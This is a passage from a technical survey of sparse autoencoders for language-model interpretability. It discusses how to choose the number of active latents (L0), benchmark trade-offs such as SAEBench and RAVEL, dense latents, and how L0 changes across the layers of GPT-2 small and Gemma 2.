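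Matching the true L0 is not enough to recover the features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mentioned earlier, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered features poorly even though their width and target L0 matched the synthetic data, which had 3,200 features with 20 present on average. TopK recovered nearly all the features in one of the two data settings. The data had 32 features per dimension, an extreme case of superposition, so L0 may not be what limited recovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a simpler counterexample among its controls, an SAE with random weights whose threshold is adjusted to give an L0 of about 25.

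Probing gives only indirect evidence about how many features are active. A probe limited to 16 latents performs poorly if the SAE splits a concept among more than 16, but it performs well even with slightly mixed latents if a few of them still separate the labelled examples. The tasks also cover only labelled concepts. The L0 that gives the best probing results therefore need not match the average number of active features in the model. Dead latents can also cause poor results at low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think dead latents explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 on the synthetic benchmark.

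### Different tasks favor different values

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The SAEs covered seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They were trained on residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The table shows the pattern on Gemma for seven of the measures. It omits the eighth, the removal of biology knowledge, which relied on only one usable test set.

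| Measure | What it tests | L0 that tends to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | High |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent fires | Often low |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent identifies a labelled concept | Sometimes moderate |
| Absorption | Whether a concept's main latents miss examples that other latents cover | High |
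| Spurious correlation removal | Whether zeroing a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Sometimes moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether zeroing one class's latents leaves other classes intact | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves the others intact | Above 400 |

RAVEL changes latents so that the language model places Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still answers that people in Paris speak French. RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation both directly test whether an SAE separates concepts. Karvonen and colleagues did not expect both measures to favor such a high L0. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent.

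This explanation is close to the one in *Sparse but Wrong*, and the better separation scores at higher L0 support that paper's claim that low-L0 SAEs mix concepts. But they are also evidence against a single correct L0. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the proxy gives an L0 of 200–250, while two measures of separation give their best scores above 400. Those scores may be higher partly because reconstruction improves with L0, which leaves less of the activation outside the latents' control.

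Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and that 50–150 is a reasonable compromise. They also found that how SAE designs ranked on reconstruction error at a given L0 did not predict how they ranked on other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at moderate L0. These results weaken the premise that lower error means a better dictionary, but they do not establish that a correct L0 exists.

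#### The effect of width

Wider SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and had higher automated interpretability scores, but they did worse on absorption, and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations. The Matryoshka design was the exception, as its absorption scores declined only slightly with width and it generally became better at removing spurious correlations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether wider SAEs were worse at removing spurious correlations because zeroing a fixed number of latents affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The decline persisted when they varied the number, so they favor feature splitting or absorption as the cause. Undertraining may also contribute, because every SAE had the same amount of training data and wider ones need more to converge. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in removing spurious correlations, but not on Pythia-160M,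 perhaps because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

### Interpretability scores and firing frequency

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction in residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 1B without significantly affecting automated interpretability scores.

This appears to conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that a low L0 often helps interpretability, but the two studies cover different ranges. The L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 run from 10 to 150, while SAEBench goes up to 1,000. Scores could stay level up to about 150 and fall at higher L0. Gao and colleagues found many dense latents in some GPT-2 small SAEs from about K = 256, especially at K = 512. The latents at K = 512 seemed to them noticeably less interpretable.

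Their reason for the change is that the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so an SAE with several hundred active latents can do almost as well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens. Such an SAE would resemble principal component analysis more than a sparse dictionary.

The scores stay level as L0 rises, even though frequent latents in the same release score slightly lower and average firing frequency increases with L0 at a fixed width. With 16,384 latents, the average frequency is 0.06% at an L0 of 10 and 0.9% at 150. The effect of frequency on the scores may be too small for this increase to matter, especially since the frequency penalty removes the densest latents.

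#### How a mixed latent can score well

Interpretability scores can stay level even if a low L0 causes mixing. In the two-feature example, the mixed latent along (0.8, 0.6) fires whenever A is present and never on B alone. The explanation "A" therefore predicts its activity perfectly and would receive the highest possible score. But using the latent to add A to an activation would also add three quarters as much B.

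The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, while mixing is a property of the decoder direction. Intervention tests such as RAVEL come closer to testing the direction, because they change latents and measure the effect on the model's answers. These tests give better results at high L0, which is consistent with interpretability scores being as good or better at low L0.

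### What dense latents represent

Automated scores can also underestimate latents that carry information. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, which did not happen when they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of other latents. The dense signal therefore seems to be in the activations, although the control matched the number of latents but not the variance removed.

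Sun and colleagues identified roles for some of these latents:

- Some track the position of a token within a sentence, a paragraph or the whole context.
- Some track whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a function word.
- Some promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and at least one pair of them affects how uncertain its predictions are.
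- One pair reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance and has no obvious interpretation.

Another group of latents seems to represent different concepts in different texts. One pair appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered the model along such pairs, a language-model judge tried to match each continuation to one side. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. These latents would score low on a test that requires one description to fit every context, even if the model uses them.

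However, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. Their categories also come mainly from SAEs with one width and one L0 per layer.

If dense features are real, they also raise the true L0. At layer 25, 21 of the dense latents, or about 20%, are letter latents, which implies roughly 105 dense latents in total. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least ten active latents to the average token. An SAE with an L0 of 10 could not represent all of them in this form and have latents left for anything else.

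### Choosing a value

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30–60 for most people who want to find features related to a model's behavior. The release labels an L0 of 10–20 "small", 30–60 "medium" and 90–150 "big". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most open SAEs with a published L0 had values below 100, which they argue is too low. They estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of 200–250, which is higher than even the "big" SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

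That estimate may not apply to Gemma 3, because the language models and SAE designs differ. The recommended SAEs are wider, but this does not explain the gap, since a wider SAE should have a higher correct L0. Google DeepMind's announcement does not compare L0 values to support its range, and the interpretability scores in the technical report do not measure mixing. The range is therefore better supported for reading latents than for steering with them, although the announcement recommends these SAEs for both.

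A low L0 does leave fewer latent activations to read. A 20-token prompt has 900 at an L0 of 45 and 4,500 at an L0 of 225. For interventions, it would be safer to compare several SAEs, including some with an L0 of 200 or more, and check whether changing a latent affects only the intended concept. If only one SAE is available, the toy models suggest that an L0 somewhat above the true value does less damage than one below it.

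Some methods try to set L0 without a full sweep:

- MDL-SAEs choose width and L0 together by looking for the shortest description of the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the comparison needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot select an L0 for a fixed width.
- AFA SAEs add latents on each token until the combined length of their contributions is close to that of the input. This assumes that the features are nearly perpendicular, and it tends to produce a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.
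- An automatic search by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso starts with a high L0 and lowers it during training to minimise $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. It worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat just above the correct value.

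## How active-latent counts vary across layers

When every layer's SAE has the same width and penalty coefficient, L0 tends to rise with depth through most of the network. In GPT-2 small, it peaks in the last third of the layers, and the rise persists even when researchers normalise the inputs.

### GPT-2 small with raw inputs

Each of the twelve SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* has 24,576 latents and an L1 coefficient of $8\times10^{-5}$. Bloom did not adjust the coefficient as norms grew with depth.

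| Layer | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | FVU | Live latents | LM loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 0.9% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 41.0 | 1.6% | 83% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 51.9 | 1.9% | 80% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 75.0 | 3.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 90.2 | 4.2% | 98% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 108.6 | 5.1% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 136.1 | 6.1% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 138.1 | 6.9% | 100% | 3.45 |
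| 8 | 65.5 | 167.4 | 7.4% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 198.4 | 8.0% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 215.1 | 8.9% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 270.1 | 6.7% | 100% | 3.57 |

L0 rises at every step up to layer 9, about three quarters of the way through the network, then falls to 54 and recovers slightly to 59. (The post's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, which does not match the 12 in its table.)

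FVU also rises at every step up to layer 9. Each SAE in this range uses more latents than the one before it and still leaves a larger share of the variance unexplained, so each layer is harder to reconstruct than the previous one. The comparison is less clear for layer 10, which has fewer active latents than layer 9 but a higher FVU. The two SAEs may be at different points on similar trade-off curves. Layer 11 has both fewer active latents and a lower FVU than layer 9, so its variance seems easier to reconstruct.

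Subtracting the language model's normal loss of about 3.3 gives a delta LM loss close to zero in the first two layers, about 0.15 from layer 4 to layer 9, and 0.22 and 0.27 in the last two layers. Bloom gives the normal loss to only one decimal place, so each value could be off by 0.05, but this doesn't affect the differences between layers. From layer 4 to layer 9, FVU nearly doubles while delta LM loss stays the same. The extra error may lie in directions that later layers hardly use, or it may do less damage because fewer layers remain to amplify it.

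The mean strength of an active latent (the sum of activations divided by L0) stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from layer 1 to layer 9, while L0 grows almost fivefold. The mean strength then rises to 4.0 at layer 10 and 4.6 at layer 11. The SAEs therefore use more latents of similar strength as depth increases up to layer 9, and fewer, stronger ones in the last two layers.

### GPT-2 small with normalised inputs

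Ge and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 small with the same width, L1 coefficient, learning rate and text corpus as Bloom's, but normalised the inputs to a length of $\sqrt{768}$. They trained two residual-stream SAEs per layer, one on the stream before the attention layer and one between the attention layer and the MLP. They also trained SAEs on the attention outputs, with an L1 coefficient 1.5 times as large.

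| Layer | L0 before attention | L0 before MLP | FVU before attention | FVU before MLP | L0 of attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 42.5 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 29.7 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 34.1 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 65.6 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 40.2 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 69.9 |
| 3 | 38.2 | 48.4 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 53.6 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 61.7 | 7.9% | 9.0% | 87.4 |
| 5 | 60.3 | 76.2 | 9.3% | 10.1% | 127.2 |
| 6 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 100.9 |
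| 7 | 79.9 | 98.6 | 11.1% | 11.7% | 103.3 |
| 8 | 89.4 | 108.7 | 12.0% | 12.7% | 122.5 |
| 9 | 100.7 | 119.6 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 107.8 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 126.2 | 13.3% | 13.9% | 100.4 |
| 11 | 120.9 | 94.2 | 14.2% | 14.6% | 22.7 |

In the residual stream before attention, L0 and FVU both rise at every layer. Before the MLP, L0 is highest at layer 10 and falls by a quarter at layer 11, so neither profile peaks in the middle layers. FVU still rises slightly at layer 11, so the drop in L0 does not show that this layer is simpler.

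With the inputs normalised, the language model's loss again levels off. It is 3.19 with the SAE at the start of the network, between 3.27 and 3.30 at every site from layer 3 to layer 10, and 3.32 and 3.39 at the two sites in layer 11.

The stream passes through the attention layer and then the MLP, so reading the two L0 columns in that order gives the sequence 7, 42, 22, 34, 28, 40, 38, 48, and so on. Every attention layer except the last raises L0. Ten of the eleven MLP layers in the data lower it, and the other raises it by less than one. Attention copies information from other tokens into the current one, so it makes sense that more latents become active. The MLP may combine several features into fewer, or its output may make some existing features too weak relative to the normalised vector to activate their latents.

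Only the attention outputs have a peak near the middle, with an L0 of 127 at layer 5 and a second high of 122 at layer 8. The residual stream accumulates these outputs, so its count can peak later than theirs. Suppose seven layers add 4, 8, 12, 16, 12, 8 and 4 features to the stream, and at each layer 10% of the features already there drop below the cut-off because the stream's growing norm makes them relatively weaker. The number of active features after each layer is then 4, 12, 22, 36, 45, 48 and 47. This total peaks at the sixth layer, two layers after the largest addition, so a late peak in the stream is compatible with the middle layers adding the most.

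L0 also rose and then fell across the layers of GPT-2 small with the normalised SAE discussed earlier, which scales each layer's penalty by the square of its mean input norm. The rise therefore appears under two ways of correcting for the norm. The fall at the end is less consistent because it does not appear in the profile before attention.

### Counts in Gemma Scope's folder names

Lieberum and colleagues plotted the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that it changes smoothly across layers. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository, which holds the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, gives each SAE's average L0 in its folder name. The table lists the five SAEs available at each of five layers, from sparsest to densest. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 25.

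| Layer | Latents | Sparsest | Second | Third | Fourth | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,000 | 13 | 24 | 53 | 142 | 304 |
| 11 | 16,000 | 22 | 41 | 80 | 168 | 393 |
| 5 | 65,000 | 17 | 29 | 53 | 105 | 211 |
| 6 | 65,000 | 17 | 30 | 56 | 107 | 208 |
| 16 | 65,000 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 128 | 244 |

The folder names do not give λ, so comparing layers requires assuming that SAEs in the same column use the same λ. On that assumption, L0 rises by 18–71% from layer 2 to layer 11 and by 16–31% from layer 5 to layer 16. L0 is almost identical at layers 5 and 6, as expected for neighboring layers if they share the same coefficients. The increases across layers are much smaller than in GPT-2 small, where Ge and colleagues' count of active latents before attention more than doubled across a similar range, from layer 3 to layer 8.

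These SAEs may come closer to a middle peak. The online demonstration that Lieberum and colleagues recommend uses a layer 20 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 71. If this SAE belongs in the third column, the counts at layers 2, 11 and 20 are 53, 80 and 71, and the highest is near the middle. This comparison relies on a guess about λ and covers only three layers.

The range of λ may also differ between layers. A user of Gemma Scope's transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, listed the lowest L0 available at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. This minimum fell from 88 at layer 10 to 5 at layer 11 and stayed below 20 for the next eleven layers. The model is unlikely to change that abruptly, so a different range of λ is a more plausible cause.

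Selecting SAEs by their L0 can reverse the apparent trend. Google's *gemma scope 2b pt res*, the description page for the same repository, calls the SAE with an average L0 closest to 100 the "canonical" one. By that rule, the canonical SAE with 16,000 latents has an L0 of about 142 at layer 2 and 80 at layer 11. Someone who compared only these SAEs would see L0 fall with depth, although it rises in every column of the table.

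### Suites with a fixed count

Differences between layers don't show up in L0 if the designers fix it in advance. Llama Scope, a suite for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, is based on TopK, which fixes L0 during training. So is the multi-layer SAE, a single SAE trained on residual-stream vectors from all layers. McDougall and colleagues set L0 targets, so the counts in their SAEs partly reflect those targets. At the same L0, a layer with more content should have a higher FVU or delta LM loss.

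*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a collection of SAEs for open models, includes SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. Their FVU is 8.0% at layer 0 and 13.6% at layer 1. As in GPT-2 small, the residual stream becomes noticeably harder to reconstruct within one layer of the start.

FVU at a fixed L0 and L0 at a fixed coefficient can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose a vector in layer P consists of four perpendicular features of strength 2, and a vector in layer Q has one feature of strength 10 and twenty of strength 1, also perpendicular. With K = 4, the SAE for P makes no error and the SAE for Q misses 14% of the squared length, so Q looks richer. If both vectors are instead rescaled to length one and a feature needs a strength of at least 0.1 to activate its latent, P has four active latents and Q has one, so P looks richer.

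### Does a weaker penalty explain the rise?

Bloom proposes that L0 rises because norms grow with depth, which makes a fixed λ less effective in later layers. If deeper vectors were just longer versions of earlier ones, FVU would also fall, because the penalty would remove less, and the mean strength of an active latent would rise. In the four-feature example from earlier sections, tripling the inputs raises this mean from 1.6 to 4.9.

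Between layers 1 and 9 of Bloom's suite, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises while the mean strength hardly changes. Bloom noticed that the fraction of variance explained falls with depth, even though L0 is higher in the deeper layers.

The effect should be clearest between layer 0 and layer 1. The mean strength of an active latent rises by a factor of 7.5 there, which suggests that the vectors become several times longer, but L0 increases by only 20%. In Ge and colleagues' normalised suite, L0 triples between the same two layers.

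If longer vectors cause the rise, normalisation should also flatten the profile. But L0 grows 4.8-fold from layer 1 to layer 9 in Bloom's suite and 4.6-fold in Ge and colleagues' suite before attention. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Ge and colleagues also divided the error by a measure of spread, removed the decoder bias and trained on more than three times as many tokens. Any of these changes could have steepened the profile and hidden any flattening from normalisation.

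Even after normalisation, a large mean vector or a few extreme coordinates can strengthen the penalty on everything else. This could explain a rise in L0 with depth only if their share of the activation vector's length falls with depth. Measuring that share at each layer would be a simple check.

Norm growth probably affects the exact counts in Bloom's suite, but it isn't enough to explain their rise. It also cannot explain the fall after layer 9, since longer vectors should activate more latents.

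### Do deeper layers contain more?

Another explanation is that the number of features present changes with depth. The designer of the normalised SAE conjectured, without testing it, that activations start out discrete because they come from a fixed set of token embeddings, and become less discrete as layers combine information from the context. They would then become more discrete again near the output, where the model predicts the next token.

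Several observations fit the first half of the conjecture. Before the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, the stream contains only the token and its position, and Ge and colleagues' SAE reconstructs 99% of its variance with seven active latents. After that layer, L0 is 42 and FVU is four times as high. L0 continues to rise as each attention layer brings in more information from the context, up to the last layer. Active latents in Bloom's suite have nearly constant strength, which also suggests that vectors grow by gaining components.

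In middle-layer SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts close to zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens of a passage. On the residual stream, it then keeps rising and gradually levels off. Curves for other layers and for the 2B model looked similar. Later tokens have more context, so their vectors may contain more features.

This suggests testing the conjecture more directly by measuring L0 by layer and position together. If context drives the rise, L0 should change little with depth for the first tokens of a passage and much more for tokens that follow a long context. If a weaker penalty drives it, L0 should rise with the norm at every position. The test should exclude the first token, whose norm can be many times larger than the others.

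*GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for Bloom's SAEs, also suggests that the true number of features may grow with depth. In its histograms of firing frequency, a hump of frequently firing latents grows at each layer. Average L0 is the sum of all firing frequencies, so the growing hump is largely the same evidence as the rise in L0.

The second half of the conjecture is harder to support. L0 falls near the end in Bloom's suite and before the last MLP in Ge and colleagues' suite, and the last attention layer's output has an L0 of only 23. These results fit a stream narrowing toward a prediction. But FVU rises during two of the falls on the residual stream, from layer 9 to layer 10 in Bloom's suite and from layer 10 to layer 11 before the MLP in Ge and colleagues' suite, so the SAEs may be leaving out features that are still present.

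A late layer could also concentrate its norm in a few directions that determine the next token. With normalised inputs, other features would then fall below the cut-off without being removed. Suppose a vector has 25 perpendicular features of strength 1, each equal to 20% of its length. If one grows to strength 10, the length rises from 5 to 11.1, and each of the other 24 falls to 9% of it. With a cut-off of 10%, L0 falls from 25 to 1, although the other 24 features still have strength 1.

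### Is the dictionary too small for some layers?

The training report for Bloom's SAEs suggests that later layers might need larger SAEs, because L0 and the sum of activations increase with depth and dense latents disappear after layer 5. If later layers represent more distinct features, an SAE of fixed width would cover a smaller share of them, which could explain some of the increase in FVU. Layer 10 would also fit this explanation, since its lower L0 and higher FVU could both result from many features having no latent.

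Limited width is a weaker explanation for the rise in L0. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, L0 stayed near 50 at one λ even as the number of latents grew 32-fold. If that held at other layers, making the SAEs wider would lower their error without much changing how L0 varies across layers. The pattern may not hold for L1 penalties, or for layers where splitting and absorption affect L0 more.

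Testing this would require SAEs of at least two widths at every layer, trained with the same λ. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B at 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and of Gemma 2 9B at 16,000 and 131,000. If some layers are short of latents, widening the dictionary should lower FVU more at those layers than at others. But the narrowest SAEs were trained on only half as much data as the wider ones, as in the width ladder.

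Zaher and colleagues found that the geometry of a layer's activations, and not only the number of features, affects how well the layer responds to extra width. A layer with a few strongly curved surfaces could therefore look as if it needed a larger dictionary to hold more concepts.

### Dead and dense latents

The dead latents in Bloom's suite are concentrated in the early layers, but their share does not explain how L0 varies across layers. Layers 0 and 2 have the same share of live latents, yet L0 rises by half between them. Every latent is alive from layer 6 to layer 11, but L0 still rises from 50 to 71 and then falls to 54.

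Correcting for dead latents makes little difference to the rise. An average live latent fires on about 0.06% of tokens at layer 0 and 0.29% at layer 9, a 4.6-fold increase, compared with a 5.8-fold increase in L0.

Dense latents appear only in the earlier layers, where they raise L0, so removing them would make L0 rise more steeply toward layer 9. Undertraining could also hide part of this rise. Ge and colleagues trained for longer and still found the rise.

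### Intrinsic dimension and probing

Researchers can also measure the complexity of activations without training an SAE, by estimating their intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring activation vectors. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set of vectors locally, which may be far smaller than the number of entries in each vector.

Intrinsic dimension and L0 could peak at different layers even if both were accurate. They would agree in an idealised case where every vector had exactly k features present and their strengths varied independently, because each vector's neighborhood would then have k dimensions. But a feature that always has the same strength when present adds to L0 without adding to the local dimension. The two can also differ on a circle, which has one dimension, because an SAE may use one, two or more latents to reconstruct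 a point on it.

Valeriani and colleagues (2023) measured intrinsic dimension in transformers trained on proteins and images. It rose in the early layers and shrank in the intermediate ones, and semantic information was clearest toward the end of this first peak. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng and colleagues found a central phase of high intrinsic dimension in five language models across three datasets. In this phase, the vectors began to transfer well to other tasks, and vectors from different models could predict one another.

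This is independent evidence that language models do something distinctive in their middle layers, but it does not match the L0 peaks in GPT-2 small, which come at layer 9 or later. The studies used different models and sampled them differently. Cheng and colleagues took one vector per passage, while L0 is an average over tokens. The lag between adding features and accumulating them could also separate the peaks, but nobody can tell from measurements on different models.

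Middle layers also often do well in probing. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) tested vectors from every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often outperformed the last one. But it also found that a prompt's token vectors tend to be more compressed in the middle of decoder-only language models. Good probe performance means that the tested information is easy to extract. This doesn't require many features, so the best layer to probe need not have the highest L0.

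### One coefficient, one count or one error level

Anyone who trains SAEs on several layers has to choose whether to hold the L1 coefficient λ (on rescaled inputs), L0 or reconstruction error constant across them. This choice affects which features can be followed from layer to layer. Bloom expected that λ would need retuning for another model or another part of the same one.

Suppose layer A has three perpendicular features with strengths 3, 2 and 1. By layer B, the model has added three more, with strengths 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and left the old ones unchanged. The table applies each rule to both layers. The second rule rescales each vector to length one and then applies an L0 penalty of 0.04, so a latent activates only if its feature's strength is at least 20% of the vector's length.

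| Held constant | Active in A | Active in B | Old features still active in B | Squared length missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 21% |
| λ of 0.04 | 3 | 5 | 2 of 3 | 3% |
| Error of at most 1% | 3 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 0% |

With a fixed L0, two unchanged features lose their latents because the new features are stronger. A researcher comparing the layers might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing them. With a fixed λ, only the weakest feature loses its latent, because its share of the vector's length has fallen from 27% to 17%. With a fixed error level, all three features keep their latents, but twice as many latents are active in layer B.

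Using the same λ at every layer is the best choice for studying the L0 profile, provided that researchers rescale the inputs and report how much of the norm comes from the mean and from extreme coordinates. An active latent then means roughly the same thing at every layer, which is that its contribution exceeds a certain share of the vector's length. Reconstruction quality still differs between layers. In Ge and colleagues' suite, FVU before attention is 1% at layer 0 and 14% at layer 11.

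Using the same L0 at every layer suits people who read latents by hand, because they have the same average number of active latents per token to read at each layer. But an L0 that suits an early layer may be too low for a later one. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that an L0 below the true value makes latents mix features, the mixing would be worse in some layers than in others, and an apparent change in the model's concepts between layers could come from the SAEs rather than the model.

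When L0 is fixed across layers, the λ needed to reach it still varies and can reveal differences between them. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* trains JumpReLU SAEs with 49,152 latents on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 4 E2B, using an adaptive Lagrangian controller instead of manual tuning at each layer. Such a controller adjusts the penalty during training until a chosen constraint holds. If the constraint is on L0 and the inputs are rescaled, the final λ shows how strong a penalty was needed at each layer, and publishing those values would let others compare the layers.

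Using the same error level at every layer is better suited to circuit analysis, because a poor reconstruction at one layer can hide a step in the computation. The number of active latents this requires depends on the error measure. Bloom's SAEs from layer 4 to layer 9 already have about the same delta LM loss, but their FVU ranges from 4% to 8%. Lowering FVU to 4% at layer 9 would take more active latents and make the rise in L0 even steeper. Delta LM loss could also understate the importance of features that matter for the model's behavior but rarely affect the next token.

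Tracking a latent across layers by its activity alone is unreliable under any of these rules. Comparing decoder directions helps, because a feature can keep its direction even when it is too weak to activate a latent. The multi-layer SAE uses a single dictionary for all layers, so the same latent can fire at several depths. In experiments with it, latents were active at more layers in larger models, whose vectors at adjacent layers are also more similar. The results were qualitatively the same when the researchers applied a learned transformation to each layer's vectors to account for changes of coordinates.

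L0 also counts a latent with almost no effect on the output the same as one that determines it. Lieberum and colleagues use a measure that weights latents by importance. They multiply each activation by the estimated effect of its decoder direction on the score of the correct next token, and then turn the sizes of these products into shares $p_i$ that sum to one. The effective number of active latents is

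$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 4 when four active latents have equal effects, but about 1.2 when one accounts for 97% of the effect and the other three for 1% each. Lieberum and colleagues report $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ only for the middle layers of Gemma 2, as a ratio to L0. Computing it at every layer would show whether the additional latents in deeper layers contribute to the model's prediction or mostly reconstruct parts of the stream that have little influence on it.
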